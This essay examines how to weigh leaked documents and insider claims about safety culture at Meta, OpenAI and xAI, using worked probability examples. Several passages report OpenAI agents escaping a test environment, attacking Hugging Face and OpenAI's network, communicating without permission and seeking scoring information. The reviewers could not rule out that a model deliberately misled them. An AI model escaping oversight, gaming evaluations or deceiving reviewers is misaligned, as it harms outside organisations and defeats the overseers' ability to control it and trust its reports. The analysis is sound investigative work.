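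The other deck, which staff shared in October 2019, combined an online survey with focus groups. *Understanding Instagram's Deep Dive into Teen Mental Health* (Fitton, Read and Thompson, 2022) reports 1,221 American and 1,282 British respondents, while Raychoudhury gives 1,296 and 1,309. The focus groups, in London and Los Angeles, involved 40 people aged 13 to 17 and lasted about two hours. Eight participants also joined a follow-up video call.

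The survey asked teenagers which of 12 feelings they had had in the past month, including loneliness and wanting to kill themselves, and then whether any of them had started on Instagram. One slide gave figures of 6% in the US and 13% in the UK for suicidal thoughts that began there. Facebook says that only 16 respondents reported such thoughts. That is about 0.6% of all the teenagers surveyed, which the company rounds up to 1%. The slide's percentages were much higher because the calculation included only teenagers who said at least one of the listed feelings had started on Instagram.

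At the hearing, Senator Ted Cruz gave the figures as 13% of British users and 6% of American users. He asked Haugen whether this was a fair account of the research, and she said it accurately described the documents she had read. Someone who had worked on the survey would probably have corrected him. Her distance from the work mattered here because she was interpreting a document, not just handing it over.

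According to another slide, teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression, and this reaction was "unprompted". But Facebook wrote in its annotations that the researchers had recruited teenagers with negative experiences, and that the discussion guide included the question "How might social media make someone's mental health worse?" The teenagers may have blamed Instagram before anyone asked them this. A transcript of the sessions would show whether they did.

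Facebook was therefore right that some of its critics had overstated the findings, although its own researchers had written the misleading "one in three teen girls" headline. In the company's defence, Raychoudhury stresses that on 11 of 12 issues, girls who had the problem were more likely to say that Instagram made it better than worse. But that result comes from the same kind of follow-up question put to the same kind of selected group, so if the sample is too small and unrepresentative to show harm, it cannot show benefit either.

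Facebook wrote the annotations two years after the research, during a public dispute. They are most useful where they give sample sizes and the wording of questions, since the researchers or anyone else with the data could expose a false figure. They are less convincing where the company contradicts its own staff. One annotation says that, "Contrary to the objectives stated in this slide", the research was designed to understand users' perceptions and not to measure how common the problems were. The objectives the researchers stated in 2019 are better evidence of what they set out to do.

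Both decks record what teenagers believed about Instagram, and neither measured its effect on them. They are good evidence that Instagram's staff had heard in 2019 that a sizeable minority of girls with body image problems thought the app made those problems worse, but much weaker evidence that the app did so. Other studies may be more informative. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that the company also surveyed tens of thousands of users in 2021 and matched their answers to data on how they used Instagram. The newspaper later published six of the leaked studies, according to *Research on Instagram and teens*, a summary by Fairplay, a campaign group that considers the reporting accurate.

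### The OpenAI employees' emails

In September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to warn them of their concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during capability tests and that the models might not be secure. Executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations. This account comes from Business Standard's reprint of the story, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

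The newspaper saw the emails, so the evidence that the employees raised the concern before the attack does not depend on anyone's memory. How well the emails support the claim that the monitoring was inadequate depends on what the two employees knew about the tests. The claim that OpenAI added no security protocols comes from the workers, who spoke anonymously. They could have known that nobody told them of any new measures, but another team might have introduced some without their knowledge.

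Business Standard does not say who chose the messages the newspaper saw. If the two employees supplied them, the emails and the interviews are not independent sources, although the emails do rule out the employees having invented the warning afterwards. The reprint contains no public response from OpenAI, only the reply the executives gave at the time.

That reply is stronger evidence of carelessness than the warning is. Employees at a large developer probably warn about many things, and after an accident it is easy to find someone who predicted it. Suppose the chance of such a warning is 0.9 at a careless company and 0.7 at a careful one. The warning is then only about 1.3 times as likely at the careless company. If executives would respond to it by insisting on the schedule with probability 0.5 at the careless company and 0.1 at the careful one, that response is 5 times as likely at the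 careless company. These values are invented, and the second ratio would fall if a later message in the same thread promised extra monitoring.

The attack makes the employees look prescient. But showing that their advice would have prevented it would require evidence that they were writing about the same kind of test and that the monitoring they wanted would have caught the models' escape.

### Ilya Sutskever's memos

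The documents Ilya Sutskever compiled in autumn 2023 are harder to classify because they combine other people's messages with his own argument. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026), The New Yorker described them in April 2026 as roughly 70 pages of memos about Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, drawing on Slack messages and personnel documents. The memo Sutskever confirmed in his deposition had 52 pages, so the magazine may also have been counting a separate memo about Brockman.

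The memos are first-hand evidence of what Sutskever believed and told the directors. A Slack message reproduced in them shows what its sender wrote, and a personnel record shows what somebody reported to the company. Sutskever's statement that the messages reveal a pattern of lying is his own inference, which a reader could reject while accepting every message as genuine.

Sutskever selected the material in the memos, although Mira Murati had already chosen the screenshots about GPT-4 Turbo for him. New Yorker reporters then chose which parts of the memos to publish. Murati told the magazine that she had shared what she was seeing with the board and stood by it. Her statement confirms that she had not changed her mind, but it doesn't independently corroborate her screenshots.

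The New Yorker also drew on memos by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded its rival Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some directors took the documents as proof that Altman could not be trusted. Amodei's memos would strengthen the case more if they described different events that he had witnessed himself than if he too had relied on colleagues' complaints.

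According to IBTimes UK, Altman disputed some of the events in the article and did not recall others, which is not the same as denying them. A message he wrote would show what he had said in it, whether or not he remembered it. For conversations that nobody recorded, the reader has only the participants' conflicting accounts.

Helen Toner checked one of Altman's statements, apparently the one about the safety committee's approval of changes to GPT-4. IBTimes UK reports that she asked for the documentation and found that the committee had not approved the most controversial features. The committee's records were better evidence than a colleague's screenshots because nobody had compiled them to make a case against Altman.

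### What a genuine document can leave out

Anyone who copies documents has to choose which ones to copy. Suppose a company runs 40 studies of a harmless product, and each has a 10% chance of producing an alarming result by accident. The chance that at least four of them look alarming is about 58%. An employee who copied only the alarming studies would give a false picture of the product, even if every document was authentic and unaltered.

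Several people selected from the Instagram research in turn. Raychoudhury says the researchers highlighted the worst results because they were looking for things to improve. Haugen then chose what to copy, and journalists chose what to quote. Facebook also made a selection when it released two decks. To check for selective use of the research, a reader would want a list of all the studies on the subject, including those neither side has published. For an email, the reader would want the full thread, with replies and attachments.

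Readers can also mistake a proposal for a decision. Senator Edward Markey quoted a 2020 internal document that called children aged roughly 10 to 12 "a valuable but untapped audience", and concluded that Facebook cared about children only for their monetary value. The phrase shows how one author argued for attracting these children. Readers could check whether the company adopted the argument by looking at later versions of the document, its distribution list and any record of approval.

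Minutes of a decision are stronger evidence. According to Haugen, notes from April 2020 show that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, refused to remove a part of the ranking formula that spread hateful and violent content, even in countries at risk of violence, if doing so would lower a key measure of user activity. But the notes did not record his reason. Haugen and a Wall Street Journal reporter guessed that he refused because staff bonuses depended on the measure, and she told the senators that this was "just our interpretation".

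A warning doesn't show what its recipients did about it. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Haugen to confirm that Facebook had repeatedly rejected its researchers' recommendations. In the exchange published by his office, she replied that the company generally put profits over people, which did not answer his question. When Cruz asked whether there had been discussions about how to respond to the research, she said she was not aware of any because she had not worked on issues concerning children.

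Facebook says in its annotations that it later let users limit sensitive content and opt out of some advertising topics. If so, it made some of the suggested changes, though they may have been inadequate or made for reasons other than the research. The best people to ask are those who received the warning. They may have reason to exaggerate how seriously they took it, but their accounts can be checked against dated product plans and later versions of the product.

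Missing files are the hardest documents to interpret. Jason Sattizahn, who was a researcher at Meta for six years, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company had buried evidence of users' negative experiences, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta ‘Consistently’ Ignores Child Safety, Whistleblowers Testify* (2025). He and other whistleblowers also alleged that Meta had erased data on child grooming. In his written answers to the senators, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he called the company's response to the allegations "dishonest, at best".

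Sattizahn's position is almost the reverse of Haugen's. He had worked on user research at Meta, so Stone's objection to her would have little force against him, but nobody can read data that no longer exists. If a file is missing, the company may have destroyed it to hide something, deleted it under an ordinary privacy rule, or never had it. Sattizahn's testimony may help to establish which of these is true, but the file's absence does not. Deletion logs, backups and messages that mention the file would be better evidence, as would the account of a colleague who had worked with it.

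How much a missing record proves depends on how likely the record would be to exist if the event had happened. Suppose a safety panel enters 95% of its approvals in a register. If an approval is missing from the register, the likelihood ratio in favour of the panel never having given it is 1 / 0.05 = 20. If the panel gives most approvals in conversation and writes down only 40% of them, the ratio is 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. Toner's discovery was strong evidence if the committee recorded nearly all its approvals, but much weaker if it gave most of them in conversation.

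## Claims about a whole company's safety culture

A company's safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how its staff treat risk when rules do not settle the matter. An insider who calls it poor is making a claim about every team, including decisions that nobody wrote down. Zohar and Luria surveyed thousands of factory workers before drawing conclusions about safety climate, whereas a former employee of an AI developer can usually draw only on her own job and what her colleagues told her.

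A claim about a company's safety culture also depends on how much care the insider thinks is enough. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in 2026, wrote that the company "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed", as quoted in *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (The Indian Express). Two colleagues could agree about every test that OpenAI ran and still disagree about whether it ran enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher who raised the test of GPT-4 in India, put the probability that AI will destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%, according to *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, reprinted from the New York Times). Fortune (2024) reports that the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun consider such fears overhyped. Someone with Kokotajlo's estimate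 would probably find any commercial developer reckless, while LeCun might find the same developer too cautious. Readers can therefore believe an insider's description of what OpenAI did without accepting the insider's judgment of whether it was careful enough.

### Leike, the 2024 letter and Robinson

Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever until both left in May 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes his parting statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*, a Romanian report that follows CNBC's, adds that, by his account, he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time, and his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power in his last few months there. His criticism of the safety culture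 covered the whole company over several years, but the shortage he described affected one team for a few months. OpenAI closed the team the week they left and said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research.

The signatories of the June 2024 open letter wrote about AI companies in general and asked for better protection for staff who raise concerns, according to NBC Washington's *Current and former OpenAI employees warn of AI's ‘serious risks'*. The criticism of OpenAI's culture came mostly from interviews that some of them gave to the New York Times. Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI from 2022 to April 2024, said it was "recklessly racing" to build AGI. He had also noticed that its safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. William Saunders, a research engineer on Leike's team who left in February 2024, objected to an attitude of releasing things first and fixing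 them afterwards.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", believed in its scientific approach to risk and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff and a new Safety and Security Committee. In Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to ‘human extinction’*, a spokesperson added that the company had a record of withholding technology until the necessary safeguards were in place, and that its many large corporate customers would not subscribe to unsafe products. The point about customers is weak because they can see whether a product works but not how the company tests its next model.

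Robinson published his essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", in the Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led work on safety transparency. He helped draft its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He mainly criticized "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. He wanted AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one human error could not cause a disaster.

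Of all these critics, Robinson had the best view of how OpenAI released its models, since he had followed a shared process 12 times. He may have known less about the research environments where the company tests unreleased models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from one of those environments, so the attack is not an example of iterative deployment. It does fit his wider complaint that OpenAI adds protection only after something goes wrong. He also extended the charge to "other labs" (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*), but his job gave him little first-hand knowledge of them.

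OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". According to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, OpenAI also said it was still strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson and OpenAI could both be right, because a company that pauses after each incident does slow down, but in the reactive way he criticised. A list of the pauses, with dates and reasons, would show how many came before any harm.

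### The dismissals of autumn 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR and Redwood Research, the outside organisations that examined the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on that investigation and on an agreement between companies to keep models' written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up.

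The open letter from the three fired OpenAI safety researchers is evidence against a long-standing bad culture there. "We could raise safety concerns and disagree openly," they wrote of the time before the dismissals, in a passage quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They called this part of what made OpenAI special and worried that its norms were now changing. But some then-current employees had signed the 2024 open letter anonymously because, according to Kokotajlo, they feared retaliation. Both accounts may be accurate for different years or different teams.

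The researchers' praise partly served their own interest, because they were arguing that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and a history of open discussion supported that argument. Their claim that colleagues had since become afraid to speak was second-hand, because the researchers had already left.

OpenAI first said that the three had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Its research leaders published a longer note on 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces. The note made these points:

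- A thorough investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three described in their letter.
- The decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for that, encourages critical debate and forgives mistakes made in good faith.
- The company was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and remained committed to embedding them.
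- It agreed that keeping frontier models monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.
- It was sad about the outcome and had valued the researchers' work, but it usually keeps employment matters private and did not think a public exchange would help.

OpenAI also said the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

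The researchers gave different accounts of what the company had told them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes posts in which Korbak said managers objected to how he communicated with METR, but only verbally and without details, although "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor models. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. Wang said the stated reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. All three denied sharing confidential information.

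The details in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal reprint, are more useful than the denials, which each side would probably have made whether or not they were true. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood. Its security staff examined their phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with him on Signal. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a proposal on monitoring with Greenblatt. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Wang said she had asked almost a year earlier to lose her access to the executive's inbox, had opened one sensitive message by mistake and had reported it. The spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem, but it is unclear what was.

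Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, who left in July 2026, took a middle position. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese report, quotes him as saying that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that the kind of information OpenAI accused them of mishandling matters a great deal. OpenAI has not specified what kind of information it was in any of these statements.

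Wang wrote that OpenAI had pushed out others before them under suspicious circumstances. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that in April 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on Superalignment, for allegedly leaking information. Zvi's *OpenAI #8* summarises Aschenbrenner's account that he had earlier received an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security. The two episodes could look like a pattern even if OpenAI enforced its rules about information fairly, because safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most engineers do and so would break those rules more often. A better test would be how OpenAI treated product engineers who used Signal for work.

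The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR, but some evidence against this has since emerged. Later in October, OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot in which staff from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share, so the pilot shows that OpenAI did cooperate, but not that METR could report freely.

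### Whether so many accounts could be wrong

There are good reasons to consider the accounts together. Leike and Robinson wrote more than two years apart, about different jobs, and most of the leaders Leike had argued with would have had no influence on what Robinson chose to write. Another critic, Kokotajlo, refused to sign a promise not to disparage OpenAI, although he believed this could cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his wealth. His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he judged the whole company correctly.

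But the accounts are not independent. Saunders worked on Leike's team. The New York Times reported that the departures of Leike and Sutskever spurred others to speak out, and that some of the 2024 group had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with existential threats from AI. Balesni, Korbak and Wang co-wrote a paper, with many others, before Balesni and Korbak joined OpenAI. Robinson wrote that he agreed with "other recently departed staff". People who choose to work on AI safety may share a strict standard, and they read the same reports, though none of this suggests that they coordinated a false story.

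When insiders judge a company's safety culture by the same standard, there is a limit to what their accounts can prove, however many there are. This example uses invented values. If the culture is poor, each safety researcher asked calls it poor with probability 0.8. If it is adequate, there is a 30% chance that all of them apply a standard so strict that it still looks poor, and each then calls it poor with probability 0.8. Otherwise, each independently calls it poor by mistake with probability 0.1. The first column of percentages shows the resulting probability that the culture is poor for a reader who starts at even odds. The second shows the probability the same reader would reach by treating all errors as independent.

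| Researchers who call the culture poor | Standard may be shared | All errors separate |
|---|---|---|
| One | 72% | 72% |
| Two | 76% | 87% |
| Six | 77% | 99.7% |

After the second account, further accounts from the same kind of researcher add almost no evidence. An account from someone outside that group, such as a product manager who thinks fears about AI are exaggerated but saw colleagues skip a required test, would add much more.

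Safety staff are still worth listening to, because they are often the only people who know how a safety test went. The same job gives them better access and perhaps a stricter standard. Their observations deserve more weight than their verdicts. For example, a New York Times story, which DT Next also reprinted, describes two employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring. Their complaints are useful because they concerned particular tests and were made while the two still worked at OpenAI, before the attack.

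When official documents repeat insider accounts, there can seem to be more witnesses than there are. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development above safety. He makes his allegations "based on information and belief", and no court has yet decided whether they are true. He also quotes a warning by current and former employees about losing control of AI. For readers who already know of that warning, its appearance in the lawsuit adds no new insider evidence.

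Bonta said OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That admission is potentially stronger evidence, because it describes events and comes from the company. To judge the culture from it, a reader would need to know how many tests OpenAI ran, how serious the incidents were and what staff did after each one. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that before the suit, OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and said it was building more isolated test environments and investing significantly more in stopping misbehaving models quickly.

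### Who speaks and who keeps quiet

The number of public critics is not enough to determine how many staff think a company's safety culture is poor, because it also depends on how many of those staff are willing to speak. In a company of 1,000 people, there could be ten public critics because 20 staff think the culture is poor and half of them speak out, or because 500 think so and 2% speak out.

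Discontented staff have more reason to speak publicly than satisfied staff do. A newspaper is likely to print the story of someone who leaves in protest. An engineer who thinks the safety reviews work well has little reason to write about them, and if she did, many readers would suspect her of promoting her employer.

Fear and legal terms, by contrast, can keep insiders from criticising a company. Until May 2024, OpenAI's standard exit papers included a promise not to criticise the company, and departing staff who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it promised to drop the clause and release former staff from it. But a threat can silence people even if nobody carries it out. The change also makes it hard to compare criticism from before and after May 2024. If former staff criticise OpenAI more often after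 that date, it may be because they are freer to speak rather than because its culture has got worse.

Some readers of Robinson's essay wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. Disclosure would help explain who can afford to speak out. But a critic who still holds shares would lose money if the criticism damaged the company, so owning shares is, if anything, a reason to think the critic more sincere.

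Some OpenAI staff are satisfied with its safety work, but the favourable statements in the press come mainly from spokespeople and research leaders, who have good access to decisions and an obvious interest in defending them. In November 2023, 95% of staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman. Kokotajlo, Leike and Aschenbrenner appear not to have signed, according to Transformer, so several of the later critics seem to have already been in a small minority on a question that mattered to the company. But the letter is poor evidence about safety, because people could sign it to save OpenAI from collapse, as Rosie Campbell's explanation of her own support for Altman suggests.

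To avoid selection bias among witnesses, a researcher could contact everyone who left in a given year, including people from sales and infrastructure, and ask them all the same questions. Even with a modest response rate, readers would learn more about the company from the answers than from another essay by someone who resigned in protest.

### A witness with a lawsuit

Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a lawsuit that Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, filed in June 2026 against the company and its parent SpaceX. Kim says he joined in 2024 as one of xAI's first hires and was soon promoted to a leadership position. He alleges that the company failed to prioritise safety, especially for its chatbot Grok, and that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, fired him in September 2025, just before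 Kim was due to give company leaders a presentation on safety. He is seeking damages. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Kim will gain if a court believes him, so his account is weaker evidence than the same account from someone with nothing to gain. Suppose he would make the allegation with probability 0.9 if it were true. If it were false, suppose he would make it with probability 0.1 without the lawsuit and 0.3 with it. The lawsuit then lowers the likelihood ratio from 9 to 3, and a reader who began at even odds would be 75% confident in the allegation instead of 90%. His account still has some value as evidence, and xAI has a stake too, since SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public for the first time when he filed the suit. Kim is now president of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, but readers can't tell from this whether his commitment to safety led to the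 dispute or grew out of it.

His allegations are also narrower than a claim about the whole company's culture. Kim says Musk expected xAI to carry out proper safety testing, and that Ba flouted Musk's instructions. If so, the problem may have been one powerful manager rather than a priority the whole company shared. Kim would then know a great deal about the teams under Ba but less about others.

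A verdict may not settle how well xAI tested Grok, because a retaliation case depends mainly on why an employer dismissed someone. A jury could find for Kim without deciding whether the testing was adequate, or find for xAI because Ba had another reason to fire him, even if everything Kim says about the testing is true. A settlement would reveal still less. Evidence disclosed during the case could be more useful, particularly the slides for the cancelled presentation and any written instructions from Musk about testing.

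### Testing the claim against a pledge on computing power

Nobody can directly check the claim that safety has taken a back seat to products, but it implies things that someone could check, such as how often safety concerns delayed a launch or whether a safety team received what its employer had promised. OpenAI made an unusually definite promise of this kind in 2023, when it announced the Superalignment team and said it would devote 20% of its computing power to the team's work over four years.

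Leike reported in May 2024 that his team had been struggling for computing power. As its joint leader, he was very well placed to know what it had requested and received. Transformer and Digi24 both took the complaint from his posts, so they count as one source. The passages they quote give no percentage, and a team can be short of computing power even when its employer provides what it promised.

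The answer also depends on what the 20% was a share of. Suppose a company can do 100 units of computing a year when it makes such a promise, and its capacity then doubles every year.

- If it owes a fifth of each year's capacity, the team should get 20 units in the first year and 160 in the fourth.
- If it owes a fifth of the original capacity every year, the team should get 20 units each time. By the fourth year that is only 2.5% of the total.
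- If it owes a fifth of one year's original capacity, spread evenly over four years, the team should get 5 units a year.

A team that received 5 units in the first year would have received far less than promised on two of these readings and been exactly on schedule on the third. The company might also have planned to deliver most of the computing power late in the four years, but it closed the team within a year of announcing it. Some members moved to other teams, and OpenAI might argue that computing power for alignment research elsewhere in the company should count towards the total.

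Later reporting has broadened the accusation. Tech Brew summarises the New Yorker's April 2026 investigation as alleging that Altman repeatedly chose to give less priority to safety commitments he had championed in public. The magazine used memos by Sutskever, who had led the team with Leike and so could be a well-placed second source on the team's computing power. But the memos date from autumn 2023 and could cover only the first months of the pledge. The magazine also used notes by Dario Amodei, but he had left OpenAI before it made the pledge, so his notes can't show whether the company kept it.

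The best evidence would be OpenAI's usage records, which should show how many hours of computing each team requested and received. Compared with the original wording of the pledge, these records could show whether OpenAI was on course to keep the pledge when it closed the team. If OpenAI was far behind, the shortfall would be evidence about more than one team, because decisions about so large a share of a company's computing power probably go to its top executives. It would suggest those executives put other uses first when safety research became expensive.

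Even then, the records for one team would leave most of the culture claim open. The staff who filter training data, monitor misuse or protect model files need different resources, and OpenAI might have given them plenty while giving Superalignment too little. It might also have given Superalignment its full share while pressing testers to finish early. Robinson's 12 launches could be checked for that pressure by comparing the time planned for each set of safety tests with the time the testers actually got.

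## What outside investigators can check

An insider who worked in one team usually has to guess about the others, but an outside investigator with access to the whole company can check directly. How much the investigator can establish depends on who set the question and whether the investigator or the company chose the records. The most detailed public example at an AI developer is an August 2026 review of the Hugging Face incident.

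### The review of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models escaped from an OpenAI cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network, as the company acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 29 July OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research were helping it with an outside assessment of the models' behavior. Two METR staff and Redwood's chief scientist wrote the assessment, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The version on Redwood's website is the same report, so the two organisations produced a single review.

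OpenAI invited the reviewers and agreed seven questions with them, including one that OpenAI added. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it or worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the review to events between 7 and 13 July. The reviewers give the period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later.

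The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They could not query the internal model that was mainly responsible, and they had to ask for each set of records because they had no direct access to OpenAI's data systems.

OpenAI first gave the reviewers about 280 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one agent (a copy of a model working on a task by itself). Its staff had found these by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, the reviewers drew 100 messages at random from the channel the agents used to communicate, and tried to trace each message to its author. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and the transcripts included the author of only three. OpenAI searched again and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts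 covered roughly 30% of the activity.

In response, OpenAI invited the reviewers back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, including some they already had. In a new random sample of 100 messages, the reviewers traced all but one to an agent in the enlarged set. With one failure in 100, the 95% upper bound on the missing share is about 5%, which is consistent with the reviewers' estimate that these agents wrote well over 95% of the messages. Without the first random sample, the reviewers might have published conclusions based on less than a third of the activity.

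The reviewers did not see OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) before publication, and checking it was outside their remit, but their findings can be compared with it. OpenAI and the reviewers name the same two models and say the attack ended on 13 July, a date Hugging Face also reports. They differ somewhat on motive. OpenAI writes that the agents thought Hugging Face might hold material relevant to their tasks, including solutions, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test would be scored. The points on which the two reports agree are not fully independent, because OpenAI supplied the reviewers' data and used their work in its own analysis.

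Some statements in the review still rely on OpenAI's word. The company attested that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing critical to the incident had happened between 26 June and 6 July. Wijk and colleagues attribute these statements to OpenAI, and including them in an outside report does not make them better supported.

The reviewers also relied heavily on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read transcripts too long for people to get through. It was one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

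The review covers almost nothing about OpenAI's practices beyond the incident. Its terms excluded whether the behaviour was part of a pattern, how well the safeguards worked, how OpenAI investigated, and what it planned to change. It therefore can't show whether the two employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring were right about OpenAI's other tests.

According to OpenAI's technical report, one internal team noticed in late May that agents were communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff who responded to a security alert traced it to a test, and the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage, responders found a serious compromise on 5 July, took the affected system offline and made changes. Testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the significance of the agents' communication was not apparent to the leaders responsible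 for detecting and responding to incidents.

This resembles the structural secrecy that Diane Vaughan found at NASA. A member of the team that noticed the agents in May could have truthfully said that people at OpenAI knew, even if the leaders could have truthfully denied knowing. OpenAI's admission that some early signals could have led to a faster response is credible because it embarrasses the company. Its statement about what the leaders knew is more convenient for them, and the outside reviewers had no mandate to check it.

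### Drawing a sample of releases

The reviewers used random sampling to test whether a set of records was complete. The same method can test a claim about many teams. Suppose a former employee says that teams at her company skip a required evaluation before release. An investigator with access could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the rule, including which releases it covers and when the evaluation must be finished.
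2. List every release in a fixed period, such as the past two years.
3. Draw releases from the list at random, across all teams and offices.
4. Compare the dates and contents of each record with the rule.
5. Interview staff whom the investigator has chosen, including the person who ran the evaluation.
6. Report the share of releases that failed, along with the number drawn and the number of records missing.

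For the second step, it is safer to build the list of releases from the systems that serve models to users than from the review board's register. A release has to pass through those systems whether or not anyone reviewed it. The register leaves out any release that never went to the board, so a list made from it in 2022 could have omitted Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India.

Suppose the investigator draws 20 releases from a large number and none has failed. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

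p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The failure rate could therefore be as high as about 14% without making 20 clean records very surprising. Larger samples give tighter bounds:

| Releases drawn, none failed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

These bounds apply to a company with many releases. If it had only 40 in the whole period, 20 clean records would leave only 20 unchecked, and the bound would fall to 4 failures in 40, or 10%.

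Whether a clean sample refutes the insider depends on what she claimed. If half of all releases skipped the evaluation, the chance of drawing 20 clean ones would be about one in a million, so the result would rule out a claim that skipping is normal. It would not rule out a claim that some teams skip the evaluation, or show that she was wrong about her own team. The investigator should check that team's releases separately and in full.

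A simple random draw can also miss a bad team. If one team makes a tenth of the releases and always skips the evaluation, 20 draws will miss it about 12% of the time. With ten teams of equal size, the investigator could draw two releases from each and be certain to catch it. But a team with two clean records could still be skipping the evaluation for as many as 78% of its releases.

Suppose an investigator looks for 20 records and finds that 16 comply, 2 break the rule and 2 are missing. The failure rate in the sample is between 10% and 20%. The investigator should report that range rather than drop the missing records, because a team that skipped an evaluation would have no record of it.

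The interviews matter because a record can comply with the rule only on paper. An engineer may have finished the evaluation on time but run a tenth of the planned tests, or a manager may have filled in the form after the launch. Staff can more easily explain such problems if the investigator picks whom to interview and managers are not present. A sampled record also has an advantage over a leaked document because nobody chose it for its contents.

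### Who could carry out the check

Several kinds of investigator could follow this procedure, with different powers.

| Investigator | Who sets the question | Access to records | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The board or executives | Potentially everything | Usually none |
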